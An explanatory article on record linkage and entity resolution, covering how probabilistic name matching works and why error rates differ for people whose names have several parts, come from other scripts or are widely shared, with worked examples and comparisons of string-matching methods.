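# Unequal Error Rates When Software Matches People by Name

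## How software decides whether two records belong to the same person

Record linkage, which computer scientists also call entity resolution or entity matching, is the task of deciding which records in one or more databases belong to the same person. Banks do it when they screen customers against sanctions lists, hospitals when they look for a patient's earlier visits, and election authorities when they search a voter roll for people who appear twice. The name is often the main evidence. Software can make a false match, treating two people's records as one person's, or a missed match, treating one person's records as belonging to different people. Both errors are more common with some names than others, especially names that have several parts, were converted from another script, or are shared by many people. Because names vary with language and ancestry, error rates tend to differ between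 linguistic and ancestral groups.

A shared identity number would remove most of the problem. In the Scandinavian countries, each resident has a single personal number for health care, tax, schools, the courts and the military, and records can be linked with only marginal error, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017). Many countries have no such number. British schools use a pupil ID, hospitals an NHS number and the tax office a National Insurance number, as *GUILD* (Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues, 2017) points out, so anyone linking school records to hospital records has to match them by name, sex, date of birth and postcode. In the United States, a funding ban has blocked a national patient identifier since 1999, DHInsights (2026) reports, and in April 2026 the Patient ID Now coalition was still asking Congress to lift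 it, according to AMIA (2026). Even where an identity number exists, records may omit it. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) describes a study of infections among children in intensive care in England in which only 51% of the laboratory records included an NHS number.

### One pair of records, stage by stage

In an invented example, a hospital has a record for Beatriz Lima Ferreira, female, born on 14 March 1987, and a benefits office has one for Beatriz Ferreira, female, with the same date of birth. Both records belong to the same woman. Such differences are ordinary. Harron and colleagues note that in Brazil, one dataset may hold all five of a woman's names and another only her first and last.

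The difference arose at capture, when somebody typed the name into a form. The software then cleans both files by putting them into a common format, for example by removing capitals, accents and stray spaces. Gilbert and colleagues warn that cleaning helps true pairs to agree but also makes records of different people more likely to link. A rule that kept only the last part of every surname would make the surnames in this pair agree, but it would also make Beatriz harder to tell from every other Beatriz Ferreira.

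Suppose each file holds 100,000 people. Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other would take 10 billion comparisons, so the software uses blocking, which means it compares only pairs that share some feature, such as a birth year. It treats all other pairs as non-matches without comparing them. Both records here have the birth year 1987, so the software compares them. If the office had blocked on the sound of the whole surname instead, the software would probably have put "Lima Ferreira" and "Ferreira" in different blocks and never compared them.

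Comparing the fields then reduces the pair of records to a short row of codes, such as "forename agrees, surname disagrees, date of birth agrees, sex agrees". The next step is to decide how much each code should count.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The standard method dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, mathematically formalized the geneticist Howard Newcombe's methods for linking vital records in *Theory for Record Linkage*. *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025) describes it as the "gold" standard for probabilistic linkage in national statistical offices. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi (2026) counts it among the most widely used probabilistic methods in American health care.

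The model uses two probabilities for each field. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. It falls below 1 because people move and marry and clerks mistype, so it mostly measures data quality. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, so it measures coincidence. Agreement on a field adds a match weight of log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds a match weight of log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithm has base 2, each point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

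If surnames agree in 90% of true pairs and 1% of pairs of different people, then m = 0.9 and u = 0.01. Agreement adds log₂(90), or 6.5 points, to the match score, and disagreement adds log₂(0.1/0.99), or −3.3 points. A single spelling difference that the software counts as disagreement therefore lowers the score by 9.8 points compared with agreement, which reduces the odds of a match by a factor of about 890.

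The other fields in the example work the same way. The date-of-birth figures follow *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to Splink, the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software. The figures for sex follow Harron and colleagues, and the forename figures are the same as the surname figures.

| Field | m | u | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forename | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
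| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.3 | −5.6 |
| Sex | 0.95 | 0.5 | +0.9 | −3.3 |

The sum starts well below zero because two records drawn at random almost always belong to different people. If the two files cover the same 100,000 people, only one pair in 100,000 is a true match, and the starting weight is −16.6. Agreement on forename, date of birth and sex raises the total to 4.1. The surnames disagree, which lowers it to 0.8, a match probability of about 63%. If they had agreed, the total would be 10.6 and the probability 99.9%.

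Agreement on other fields can offset a disagreement. In Splink's example, the date of birth and city disagree, but agreement on forename, surname and email address raises the pair's total weight to 9.48, or a probability of 0.999. Many systems also give partial credit for similar spellings, using a string comparator (a formula that scores how alike two spellings are). STC's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, from the administrator's manual for Arizona's immunisation registry, describes a method that sets a minimum similarity and lowers the weight in proportion as the score falls from perfect to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.8, a surname pair scoring 0.95 would lose a quarter of the 9.8 points and still add 4.0.

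A threshold turns the score into a decision. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds, linking pairs above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and sending those in between to a person. They proved that ranking pairs by the ratio of m to u leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any chosen levels of the two errors. That mattered because undecided pairs "require expensive manual linkage operations". An organisation that can't afford manual review can merge the two thresholds into one. If the benefits office has no reviewers and accepts only pairs that score above 7, roughly 99% probability, it will miss the match between Beatriz's records.

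She has a better chance with clerical reviewers, though how much better depends on what they can see. According to Doidge and colleagues, people outperform the algorithm only when they have extra material, such as the original handwritten form. Reviewers also catch false matches far more readily than missed ones, because they mostly see pairs that the software has linked or nearly linked, not the rejected pairs where missed matches would be.

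The calculation relies on assumptions, some of which directly affect names. One is that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among true pairs and among false ones. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* gives an obvious exception: two records that agree on a female given name will nearly always agree on sex too, so using both fields counts some evidence twice. Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage fairly robust to this when the records hold enough identifying information. Doidge and colleagues broadly agree for ranking pairs, but say that reading the scores as probabilities requires stronger assumptions. The 63% above is therefore best used to rank that pair against others.

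One of Fellegi and Sunter's methods for calculating the weights also makes a less discussed assumption, that the probability of misreporting a name doesn't depend on the name. In practice, the same m-probability is then used for everyone. Suppose that surnames agree in 95% of true pairs for nine-tenths of a population and in only 45% for the remaining tenth. The average is still 0.9, so the penalty for disagreement is still 3.3 points. For the smaller group the right penalty would be 0.8, because disagreement there is only weak evidence that two records belong to different people. That group's true pairs disagree more often and lose too many points each time. The u-probability can mislead in a similar way where many people share a few surnames, which is why Fellegi and Sunter gave more weight to agreement on a rare name, a refinement now called term-frequency adjustment.

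### Rules, scores and trained models

The simplest systems use exact rules instead of scores, a method called deterministic linkage. For example, a system might accept a pair of records if surname, date of birth and postcode are all identical, and otherwise try the next rule. England's national hospital database joins a patient's admissions in three such steps, using NHS number, date of birth, sex, postcode and the hospitals' own patient numbers. Exact rules rarely produce false matches, since two people seldom share all the same details, but any typing error can cause a missed match. A rule that required identical surnames would not match Beatriz's records.

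Software often applies the rules first, then scores the records that remain unmatched. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* to link babies' hospital records to their mothers' without names, relying on details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. Exact matching linked 42% of the babies, and scoring with some additional variables raised that to 98%.

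Trained models learn from pairs of records whose true status is known, instead of using hand-set rules. Such pairs are hard to get. Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution*, used fingerprints to establish which records belonged together, and reported substantial gains over earlier methods, especially for women and minorities. Few organisations have comparable data. Training pairs taken from an earlier linkage or labelled by a clerk include whatever mistakes the linkage or the clerk made.

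### Confirming, searching and removing duplicates

Software uses the same comparison for several jobs, and the risk of a false match differs enormously between them. To confirm a claimed identity, it compares one record with one other, as when a clerk checks an application against the file under the number the applicant gave. To search a list, it compares one person with everyone on it, as in screening a passenger against a no-fly list. To remove duplicates, it compares the records in a file with each other.

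Suppose the software wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. Confirming one person's identity takes a single comparison, so that risk arises once. Checking someone against a list of 10,000 other people takes 10,000 comparisons, with nearly a one in ten chance of at least one false match. A file of 100,000 people contains about 5 billion pairs, so a search for duplicates would produce about 50,000 false matches without other safeguards.

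False matches in a file of duplicates can also spread. If record 1 links to record 2 and to record 3, most systems link 2 and 3 as well, so one wrong link can merge two people's entire histories. Some methods avoid comparing every pair. For example, the Census Bureau (2026) uses its own validation system to assign each voter registration a personal key, then uses the keys to measure duplicates within and across state files. Matching errors still occur with this method, but they occur when the keys are assigned.

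### Error rates and their denominators

A false match rate is the number of false matches divided by a total, but studies use different totals. Fellegi and Sunter divided by all pairs of records from different people. Others divide by the links that the software accepted. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, count records instead, and class each one as a correct, false or missed match.

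The mother-and-baby study shows how much an error rate can depend on how it is calculated. Harron and colleagues checked their method against 72,817 babies whose mothers they knew from NHS numbers. The method linked 72,520 of them, 636 to the wrong mother, so the false match rate was 0.9% of accepted links. There are more than 5 billion possible wrong pairings of these babies and mothers, and as a share of those, the same 636 errors give a rate of about one in eight million. The missed match rate, usually calculated as a share of true matches, also depends on what counts as a miss. Only 297 babies (0.4%) had no link at all, but adding the 636 who were linked to the wrong mother instead of the right one brings the total to 933 (1.3%).

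American hospitals often quote a "match rate", the share of records that were matched to another record. This is less useful than either because it is hard to interpret without knowing how many records should have been matched. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress lists among its findings that health care has no standard definition of the term. DHInsights reports that the MATCH IT Act, which two senators introduced in August 2026, would direct the health department to set standards for measuring match rates.

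Overall accuracy, the share of all pairs that the software classifies correctly, is worse still, because nearly all pairs are non-matches. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, built a mock no-fly list in which 0.63% of the pairs were true matches. Software that never matched anybody would have been more than 99% accurate on it. Two groups can also have the same accuracy but fare quite differently, as in this invented example with 1,000 pairs from each.

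| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the same person | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs from different people | 900 | 900 |
| Missed matches | 2 | 18 |
| False matches | 18 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Missed match rate (of same-person pairs) | 2% | 18% |
| False match rate (of different-people pairs) | 2% | 0.2% |
| False match rate (of accepted links) | 15.5% | 2.4% |

A gap like this between groups is called a disparity, which also has more than one definition. Lam and colleagues subtract the error rate of non-Hispanic white people from each other group's rate. With Group A as the baseline, Group B's disparity in missed matches is 16 percentage points. Shahbazi and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate, here 10%, and tolerate a disparity of up to 0.2. By subtraction, Group B's disparity is 0.08 and the software passes. By division, which they present as equally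 valid, it is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or 0.44, and the software fails. When error rates are low, subtraction gives a small disparity even if one group's rate is many times another's, so a verdict of "fair" is hard to interpret without the error rates.

### Which error does the harm

Which error is worse depends on what the match is used for. On a watchlist, a false match harms an innocent person, whom the airline questions or the bank refuses. A missed match lets the listed person through, and the harm falls on others. When someone has to prove they are eligible for a benefit or to vote, a missed match harms that person, because the software fails to find the record that would prove it. So Group A would bear most of the harm at the airport and Group B at the benefits office.

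The consequences of a link matter most, and they can differ within a single agency. A welfare office that looks for a claimant's earnings history may harm the claimant by missing it. If the same office checks its claimants against a register of deaths, a false match could stop payments to someone who is alive.

Fellegi and Sunter let the user choose thresholds that minimise the expected loss from false matches, missed matches and manual review. Their formula does not specify whose losses to count. A bank that worries more about being fined for missing a sanctioned customer than about complaints from customers it wrongly stops has good reason to set a low threshold for declaring a match. Most of the resulting false matches will then involve people whose names resemble those on the sanctions list.

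## How one person's name comes to be recorded in several ways

Many forms have one box for a first name and one for a last name, which suits people with exactly one of each. Everyone else has to decide what to put in each box, or a clerk decides for them, and two clerks can reasonably decide differently. A name in another script also has to be converted to the Latin alphabet. One name can end up with several spellings, which causes missed matches, and different names can end up with the same spelling, which causes false matches.

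### Names that don't fit two boxes

Spanish speakers commonly have two family names, usually the father's followed by the mother's. W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, gives the example of María José Carreño Quiñones, the daughter of Antonio Carreño Rodríguez and María Quiñones Marqués. Her given name is María José. A clerk who takes the last word for the surname will record her as María Quiñones, perhaps with Carreño as a middle name. Another may keep only Carreño, hyphenate the two surnames, or run them together because the form doesn't accept spaces. Her mother could easily be recorded as María Quiñones too, if a form has room for only one surname.

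Brazilian names usually put the mother's family name first, so a rule that keeps only the first surname keeps the father's name for a Spaniard and the mother's for a Brazilian. Short words between surnames, such as "de" and "e", appear in some records and not in others. Marriage can add another version. W3C describes a woman whose surnames changed from Padilla Falto to Padilla de Pérez when she married.

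A patronymic is a name formed from the father's name. The singer Björk Guðmundsdóttir is the daughter of Guðmundur Gunnarsson, whose own father was Gunnar. Both names fit a form's first-name and last-name boxes, but software that uses shared surnames to identify relatives will not link them. In the Malay name Isa bin Osman, "bin" means "son of". A clerk could enter the last name as Osman, bin Osman or Binosman, or even as Isa if the clerk knows him as Mr Isa, which is the correct form of address. Russians have a patronymic between the given name and the family name, and a form without a middle-name box omits it. Most Russian surnames also change with sex, so Boris Yeltsin's wife was Naina Yeltsina, though an office abroad might well register her under her husband's spelling.

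A traditional Arabic name can list several generations of a family. W3C's example is Abu Karim Muhammad al-Jamil ibn Nidal ibn Abdulaziz al-Filistini, which means "father of Karim, Muhammad, the beautiful, son of Nidal, son of Abdulaziz, the Palestinian". Only Muhammad is the man's given name. A rule that kept the first and last words would produce "Abu al-Filistini", or "father of the Palestinian".

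Experts also have to choose how to record a name. Passports worldwide follow *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), a standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The standard generally divides a name into two parts and lets the issuing country decide where to divide it. ICAO gives the example of Abu Bakr Mohammed ibn Zakaria al-Razi, a Persian scientist who lived about 1,100 years ago, whose surname on a passport could be either "al-Razi" or "ibn Zakaria al-Razi". The article "al" can also be written in different ways or dropped, so al-Razi may appear as Al Razi, Alrazi or Razi.

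In Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Hungarian names, the family name comes first. People who fill in a form's name boxes in the order they say their names will therefore swap their family and given names. Hennepin County's *Names and addresses*, a US local government guide to form design, recommends a single box for the full name where possible to avoid this. Some people also rearrange their names for foreigners. According to W3C, Yao Ming, whose family name is Yao, might write his as Fred Yao Ming or Fred Ming Yao.

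Most Chinese given names have two characters, and romanisation (conversion into the Latin alphabet) often leaves a space between them. A system may then treat the second part as a middle name and drop it. In some families, siblings share the first part as a generation name, so dropping the second removes the only part that distinguishes them. Mao Ze Dong's brothers and sister were Mao Ze Min, Mao Ze Tan and Mao Ze Hong, and all four would become Ze Mao.

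Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2024), in *Decolonising Data Systems*, report a complaint from a participant at an event for Hong Kong migrants. Britain's National Health Service addressed letters to this person by surname and the first character of the forename, a combination shared across the extended family, and the recipient was afraid to open them in case they were about a relative's health. Researchers have also shortened names. One method for linking old American censuses reduced Chin Fung, Chin Hing and Chin Lung to Chin. Lam and colleagues also cite a census linkage that matched only 3.6% of male Chinese migrants between 1880 and 1900, against 16.3% of English migrants. Names may not explain the whole gap, since some migrants will have died or left the country in between.

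Many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only one name. W3C warns that they will type "." or "Mr." if a form requires a surname. Two strangers can then have the same recorded surname, and one person can have two if he types "." in one office and "Mr." in another.

People use a middle name on one record and leave it out on another, and some go by their middle name. Initials do not always stand for given names. In the Philippines, the J in Maria J. Go stands for Jimenez, her mother's maiden name. In Kerala, the initials of the politician V. S. Achuthanandan stand for his family name and his father's name, and his own given name, Achuthanandan, comes last.

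South Asian Muslims often abbreviate Mohammed to Md. Software without a list of such abbreviations will treat Md and Mohammed as different names, and a cleaning rule that strips professional titles may delete Md because it looks like the medical title MD. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* points out that most cleaning procedures were developed in English-speaking settings and work less well elsewhere.

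A passport's machine-readable zone, below the printed details, can alter a name because it allows only unaccented capitals and a filler symbol. Under ICAO's rules, D'Artagnan becomes DARTAGNAN, while Marie-Elise becomes two separate names. The letter Ü can become UE, UXX or U, so a German Müller could be MUELLER, MUXXLLER or MULLER. The name must also fit into 39 positions. In one of ICAO's examples, Abdullah Muhammad ibn Umar ibn al-Husayn Fakhr al-Din al-Razi is cut off after Fakhr.

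### Arabic: supplying the vowels

Transliteration converts a name letter by letter, while transcription writes down roughly how it sounds. Most Latin spellings of Arabic names are transcriptions. Arabic writers normally omit the short vowels, which leaves much of the spelling to the person converting the name.

The name محمد, usually Mohammed in English, is written with four consonants, roughly m-h-m-d. Anyone converting it to the Latin alphabet has to choose the vowels, which depend on the regional accent and the language, and decide whether to double the second m, which Arabic marks with an optional sign. Spelling also varies with the habits of the target language, so the poet known in English as Omar Khayyam is Omar Chajjam in German.

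ICAO lists 16 spellings of Mohammed. Two of them appear twice, which leaves 14, and some countries end the name in t instead of d, which makes 28. The scientist's full name offers three further choices, between Zakaria and Zakariya, ibn and bin, and al and el. Each doubles the total, so the name has 224 possible spellings before anyone makes a mistake. (ICAO's own figure, with the repeats, is 256.)

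Some countries keep an approved Latin spelling of each citizen's name in their registers. More often, according to Ellis's article on Arabic names in travel documents, Arabic speakers choose their own spelling when they apply for a document, and so collect several spellings as they travel. *Conducting Effective Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Diligence on Non-Latin-Based Entities* (2023), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes an online count of at least 112 recognised spellings of the name of Moammar Qaddafi, the former Libyan leader.

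Conversion also merges different names. The Arabic names Sālim (سالم) and Salīm (سليم) differ in which vowel is long, but both commonly become Salim in English. A database that holds only the Latin spelling cannot separate them.

For the machine-readable zone, ICAO recommends a letter-for-letter table that gives each Arabic spelling one Latin equivalent and lets software recover the original. An X means that the next one or two letters stand for a single Arabic letter. Mohammed becomes MXHMD, and the two Salims remain distinct as SALM and SLYM. But few people would recognise these spellings, and the printed name on the same page may still read Mohammed. A clerk who copies the printed name and a scanner that reads the zone below it would then record the same traveller differently.

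### Chinese: languages, spelling systems and tones

The pronunciation of a Chinese character depends on the reader's language. The surname 周 is Zhou in Mandarin and something like Chow in Cantonese, so anyone romanising it must first choose a language.

The next choice is the spelling system. Mainland China uses Pinyin, which linguists developed for Mandarin in the 1950s. Older documents, and many from Taiwan, use the earlier Wade–Giles system. The Hong Kong government spells Cantonese names by loose conventions that go back to nineteenth-century British missionaries. Jyutping, which the Linguistic Society of Hong Kong introduced in 1993, has one spelling for each Cantonese sound.

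The last step is to record or discard the tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes otherwise identical syllables. Mandarin has four tones and a neutral one, and Cantonese has six. Pinyin marks Mandarin tones with accents, which databases often ignore, and Jyutping marks Cantonese tones with a number after each syllable. The Hong Kong and Wade–Giles spellings on most documents do not mark tones.

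The table shows how five surnames are spelled in different systems, with Pinyin tones also written as numbers. Most of the Cantonese spellings come from Lam and colleagues.

| Surname | Pinyin | Wade–Giles | Jyutping | Hong Kong spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 周 | Zhou1 | Chou | Zau1 | Chow, Chau, Chiau |
| 趙 | Zhao4 | Chao | Ziu6 | Chiu |
| 邱 | Qiu1 | Ch'iu | Jau1 | Chiu |
| 黃 | Huang2 | Huang | Wong4 | Wong |
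| 王 | Wang2 | Wang | Wong4 | Wong |

Even without tones, the surname 周 has six spellings here. One spelling can also represent several surnames. A Chiu from Hong Kong may be a 趙 or a 邱, and a Taiwanese Ch'iu also becomes Chiu once a system drops the apostrophe. Jyutping is consistent, but it spells 黃 and 王 the same way because Cantonese speakers pronounce them identically.

Many different Chinese given names have the same spelling in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin in the Latin alphabet. *How accurate are gender detection tools* started with a database of 172,624 Chinese given names in Pinyin and had 52,414 left after removing duplicates, though some of the duplicates may have been the same characters listed twice.

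In *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023), researchers linked survey participants in North Carolina to a commercial database. They had standardised the participants' names to Pinyin, but the commercial records might have used another romanisation system, so they also worked out the Wade–Giles equivalents. Pinyin surnames alone agreed in about 140,000 pairs of records, first names in about 10,000, and both in only 441.

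Similar difficulties arise within Japanese alone. The surname 東海林 can be read as Tōkairin or Shōji, and Shōji can also be written 庄司, 庄子 or 小路. Japanese people therefore commonly give a phonetic version of their name alongside the characters.

### Testing Jyutping and Pinyin for data linkage

Hong Kong's spellings are so irregular that a database might do better to store the Jyutping or Pinyin version of each name. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Name Encodings*, tested this on 771 names from Hong Kong school class lists, which gave each name in Chinese characters and English. All but 20 of the names were Cantonese. The researchers used software to convert the characters to Jyutping and Pinyin, and converted names by hand when the software couldn't.

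The students had 123 different surnames in Chinese. These became 152 in Hong Kong spelling because some characters had several spellings. Jyutping reduced the 123 to 117, Pinyin with tones to 120 and Pinyin without tones to 108. The number of distinct forenames fell from 743 to 641 in Jyutping and 679 in Pinyin. Pinyin kept more forenames distinct because Hong Kong parents like variations on names that sound similar in Cantonese. Six students had forenames pronounced Paak3Hei1, all with different characters, and Pinyin split them into four spellings.

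The researchers then tried blocking on each version of the surname. Recall is the share of pairs with the same Chinese surname that were placed in the same block. Precision is the share of pairs in the same block that had the same Chinese surname.

| Version of surname | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong spelling | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Jyutping with tones | 100% | 74.6% |
| Pinyin with tones | 99.6% | 82.7% |
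| Pinyin without tones | 99.6% | 76.1% |

Hong Kong spelling separated nearly a third of the matching pairs. Adding tones to Pinyin raised precision by 6.6 percentage points and left recall unchanged, although Lam and colleagues write in their abstract that tones improved recall. Tones raised precision more, from 31.8% to 50.4%, when the blocks used only the first two letters of the Pinyin surname.

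These results favour the new encodings less than they appear to, because the test measured whether different people with the same surname were grouped together, not whether one person's records were. If a family always spells its name Chow, other families' use of Chau causes no missed matches and helps to tell the families apart. Hong Kong spelling distinguished 770 of the 771 full names, slightly more than Pinyin with tones (769) or Jyutping (767). Consistent encodings would help people whose own spelling varies between records, but the study could not test this because it had only one record for each student.

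They also require information that most Western databases lack. Software can derive Jyutping from Chinese characters but not reliably from a romanized spelling such as "Chiu", and Lam and colleagues know of no method that consistently restores lost tones. Guessing from the frequency of tone patterns might help a little, since the ten most common patterns covered 38.3% of the names in Jyutping and 45.0% in Pinyin. Lam and colleagues also suggest asking people to say their names aloud in their mother tongue and having software transcribe the recording. Storing the original characters would be simpler, though it has drawbacks, which are discussed later with the other remedies.

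A database that holds characters can use alternatives to Jyutping. *An Improved Chinese String Comparator for Bloom Filter Based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* describes a scheme that turns each character into four letters based on its stroke order. The scheme ignores pronunciation, but some different characters still get the same code. New romanisations also continue to appear. *Toward a Cross-Lingual Romanization Ecosystem for Sinitic Languages* (2026) introduces one for Cantonese, paired with a Mandarin counterpart, and its developers have released software that converts it to and from Jyutping. Being able to convert it makes it less of a problem than earlier additions, provided that people record which system they used.

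### Cyrillic and Bengali

There are several official tables for converting Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet, so one name can have several spellings, even though Cyrillic has letters for its vowels, which should make conversion easier. The Russian forename Юрий is IURII in ICAO's table, Yuriy in the system that American and British mapping authorities use, and Yurij in one version of a Russian state standard. English newspapers usually print Yuri. Yeltsin becomes ELTSIN in a passport that follows ICAO's table. In both cases the first letter changes, so software that compares only names with the same initial will not compare the two spellings.

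ICAO's table also depends on the language. It converts Г to G in Russian and H in Ukrainian, and И to I in Russian and Y in Ukrainian. A man from a bilingual Ukrainian family might have a Soviet birth certificate with the Russian form of his name, Григорий, and a Ukrainian passport with the Ukrainian form, Григорій. The table converts these to GRIGORII and HRYHORII.

Different letters can also merge. In Russian passports, Е, Ё and Э all become E. This sometimes helps, because Russian writers often leave the dots off Ё. One man's name may appear in Russian as both Королёв and Королев, but either spelling becomes KOROLEV in his passport. Someone who writes the name down by ear will probably put Korolyov.

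The Bengali script, like most scripts of India, gives each consonant a built-in vowel and uses added marks for other vowels. The surname মণ্ডল can therefore be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. Transliterating it letter by letter, with the built-in vowel written as "a", gives Mandala. Bengali speakers don't pronounce the final vowel, and dropping it gives Mandal. They also pronounce the built-in vowel more like "o", so spelling the name by ear gives Mondol. Many families use Mondal, a compromise between Mandal and Mondol.

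Writing the built-in vowel as "o" also merges different Bengali spellings. Bengali has a separate mark for a full "o", so খ on its own and খ with that mark can both become "kho". Software that applies such rules to millions of names repeats any poor choice in the rules, a problem that also arises with India's machine-transliterated voter lists.

### When old paper records are digitised

Digitisation also introduces errors. Text-recognition software turns an image of a page into characters, and it can confuse similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m" or "q" and "g". In other scripts, a smaller error can change a name more. The Arabic letters for r and z differ by one dot. So do the Chinese characters 王 (Wang) and 玉 (Yu), so a speck on the paper can cause the surname Wang to be romanised as Yu, which has no letters in common with it. Some programs check their readings against a word list, and may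 replace a rare name with a more common one that looks similar.

When a scanner misreads a letter in the name on a passport, the error can go unnoticed because the name has no check digit. The document number and the dates do have check digits, which are calculated from them and allow the scanner to detect a misreading.

Machine translation causes a different kind of error, because translation programs convert meanings and many names have a meaning. A program might translate "al-Jamil", from W3C's Arabic example, as "the beautiful". It may also recognise a name but choose the wrong reading. For example, the character 单 is usually pronounced "dan", but as a surname it is "Shan".

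*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) studies how to tell Chinese authors apart. Its researchers used Google Translate for the titles and abstracts of articles but not for the authors' names, because Google Translate often handles Chinese names poorly. Ordinary Pinyin software also had trouble with characters that have special readings in names, so the researchers built their own table of 8,105 characters from a dictionary that lists those readings.

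When an archive digitises old files, the software first recognises the characters, then divides the name into fields, then romanises it. Each step works on the output of the one before, so if the software takes the first character of a given name for part of the surname, the record will stay wrong even if the romanisation is correct. Lam and colleagues cite work by Hannah Postel showing that dividing and ordering the parts of Chinese names correctly can substantially improve linkage rates.

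### One man in four databases

Consider an invented man from Bangladesh, Mohammad Rafiqul Islam Mondal, whose surname is মণ্ডল. After he moves to Britain, four databases hold his name.

| Database | First name | Last name |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | Md Rafiqul Islam | Mondal |
| Hospital | Md | Mondal |
| Bank | Mohammad Rafiqul | Islam Mandal |
| Tax office | Rafigul | Islam |

The passport uses the customary abbreviation Md for Mohammad. The hospital copied his details from the passport, but its software kept only the first word of his given names. At the bank, he wrote Mohammad in full, and a clerk took the last two words for a double surname. The spelling Mandal came from a school certificate whose issuer had romanised the surname by its letters rather than its sound. The tax office scanned a paper card on which he had left out Mohammad, as he does in daily life. The card had no room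 for Mondal, so Islam became his last name. The text-recognition software also read the q in Rafiqul as a g.

The four databases make six pairs, each with two name fields to compare. If the software requires exact agreement, only one of those 12 comparisons succeeds, that of the surname Mondal in the passport and hospital records. If date of birth and sex agree, the match weights from the earlier example of Beatriz give that pair a score of 0.8, or a match probability of 63%, and give the other five pairs a score of −9.0, or about 0.2%.

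Only the g is a plain recording error. Md and Mohammad are both correct, as are Mondal and Mandal, and he was free to leave Mohammad out. The other differences come from forms and how people and software fill them in. The hospital dropped Rafiqul Islam, the bank moved Islam and the tax card left out Mondal. The spelling was correct in all three records, but each misplaced or discarded part of the name he had supplied.

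The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The tax office can correct Rafigul and make room for longer names. Mandal isn't wrong, so the matching software has to allow for it. According to OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem*, the developers of a sanctions database began by trying to choose one official form of each name, but gave up because people often have several equally valid names. In one of their examples, the same person appears as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller.

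It is often hard to tell from the records alone whether a difference in someone's name is genuine or a recording error. In North Carolina's voter register, where each voter keeps a permanent number, Lam and colleagues compared the names in successive annual copies. Surnames differed in 0.67% of cases and forenames in 0.17%. Marriage probably accounts for much of the gap, but the figures combine genuine changes of name with recording errors. Genuine differences and errors may also affect the same people. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* suggests that typing errors may be more common in names that are rare in a given country, and immigrants' names are often rare there and often have several correct spellings.

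## How spelling and sound comparisons score different kinds of names

Software that required identical names would miss most links between the four records of Mohammad Rafiqul Islam Mondal. Most linkage software therefore uses a comparator that can score two names as a partial match. Levenshtein distance counts the typing changes that separate two names, and Jaro–Winkler similarity counts the letters they share. Soundex reduces each name to a code for its sound. Token comparison matches the parts of a name, called tokens, one by one.

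The table shows how all four comparisons score the same pairs of names. A score of 1 means a perfect match, capitals don't matter, and a space counts as a character.

| Pair | Levenshtein | Jaro–Winkler | Soundex | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopherson / Christophersen | 0.93 | 0.97 | C623 / C623 | 0.93 |
| Li / Lee | 0.33 | 0.65 | L000 / L000 | 0.33 |
| Xalxo / Khalkho | 0.43 | 0.68 | X420 / K420 | 0.43 |
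| Garcia Marquez / Garcia | 0.43 | 0.89 | G625 / G620 | 1.00 |
| Garcia Marquez / Marquez | 0.50 | 0.48 | G625 / M622 | 1.00 |
| Yao Ming / Ming Yao | 0.00 | 0.42 | Y552 / M520 | 1.00 |
| Li / Liu | 0.67 | 0.91 | L000 / L000 | 0.67 |

In each of the first six rows, both versions of the name could belong to the same person. Li and Lee are two spellings of the Chinese surname 李, and Xalxo and Khalkho are two spellings of a surname from the Oraon people of eastern India. Li and Liu are different surnames.

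*The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which simulates Germany's plan to base its 2031 census on government registers, sorts pairs of names into three bands, with Jaro–Winkler cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.7. With those cut-offs, the two Christophersons fall in the top band, while Li/Lee and Xalxo/Khalkho fall in the bottom one with names that have nothing in common. Li/Liu also falls in the top band, so no single cut-off can accept Li/Lee and reject Li/Liu.

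### Levenshtein distance: counting edits

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. The software finds it by filling in a grid, in which e(i, j) is the cost of turning the first i letters of one name into the first j letters of the other:

e(i, j) = the smallest of e(i−1, j) + 1, e(i, j−1) + 1, and e(i−1, j−1) + c

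Here c is 0 if the two letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The grid's first row and column count up from 0, and its last cell holds the distance, e. *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage* (Yancey, 2005), a US Census Bureau report, converts the distance to a similarity of 1 − e/n, where n is the length of the longer name.

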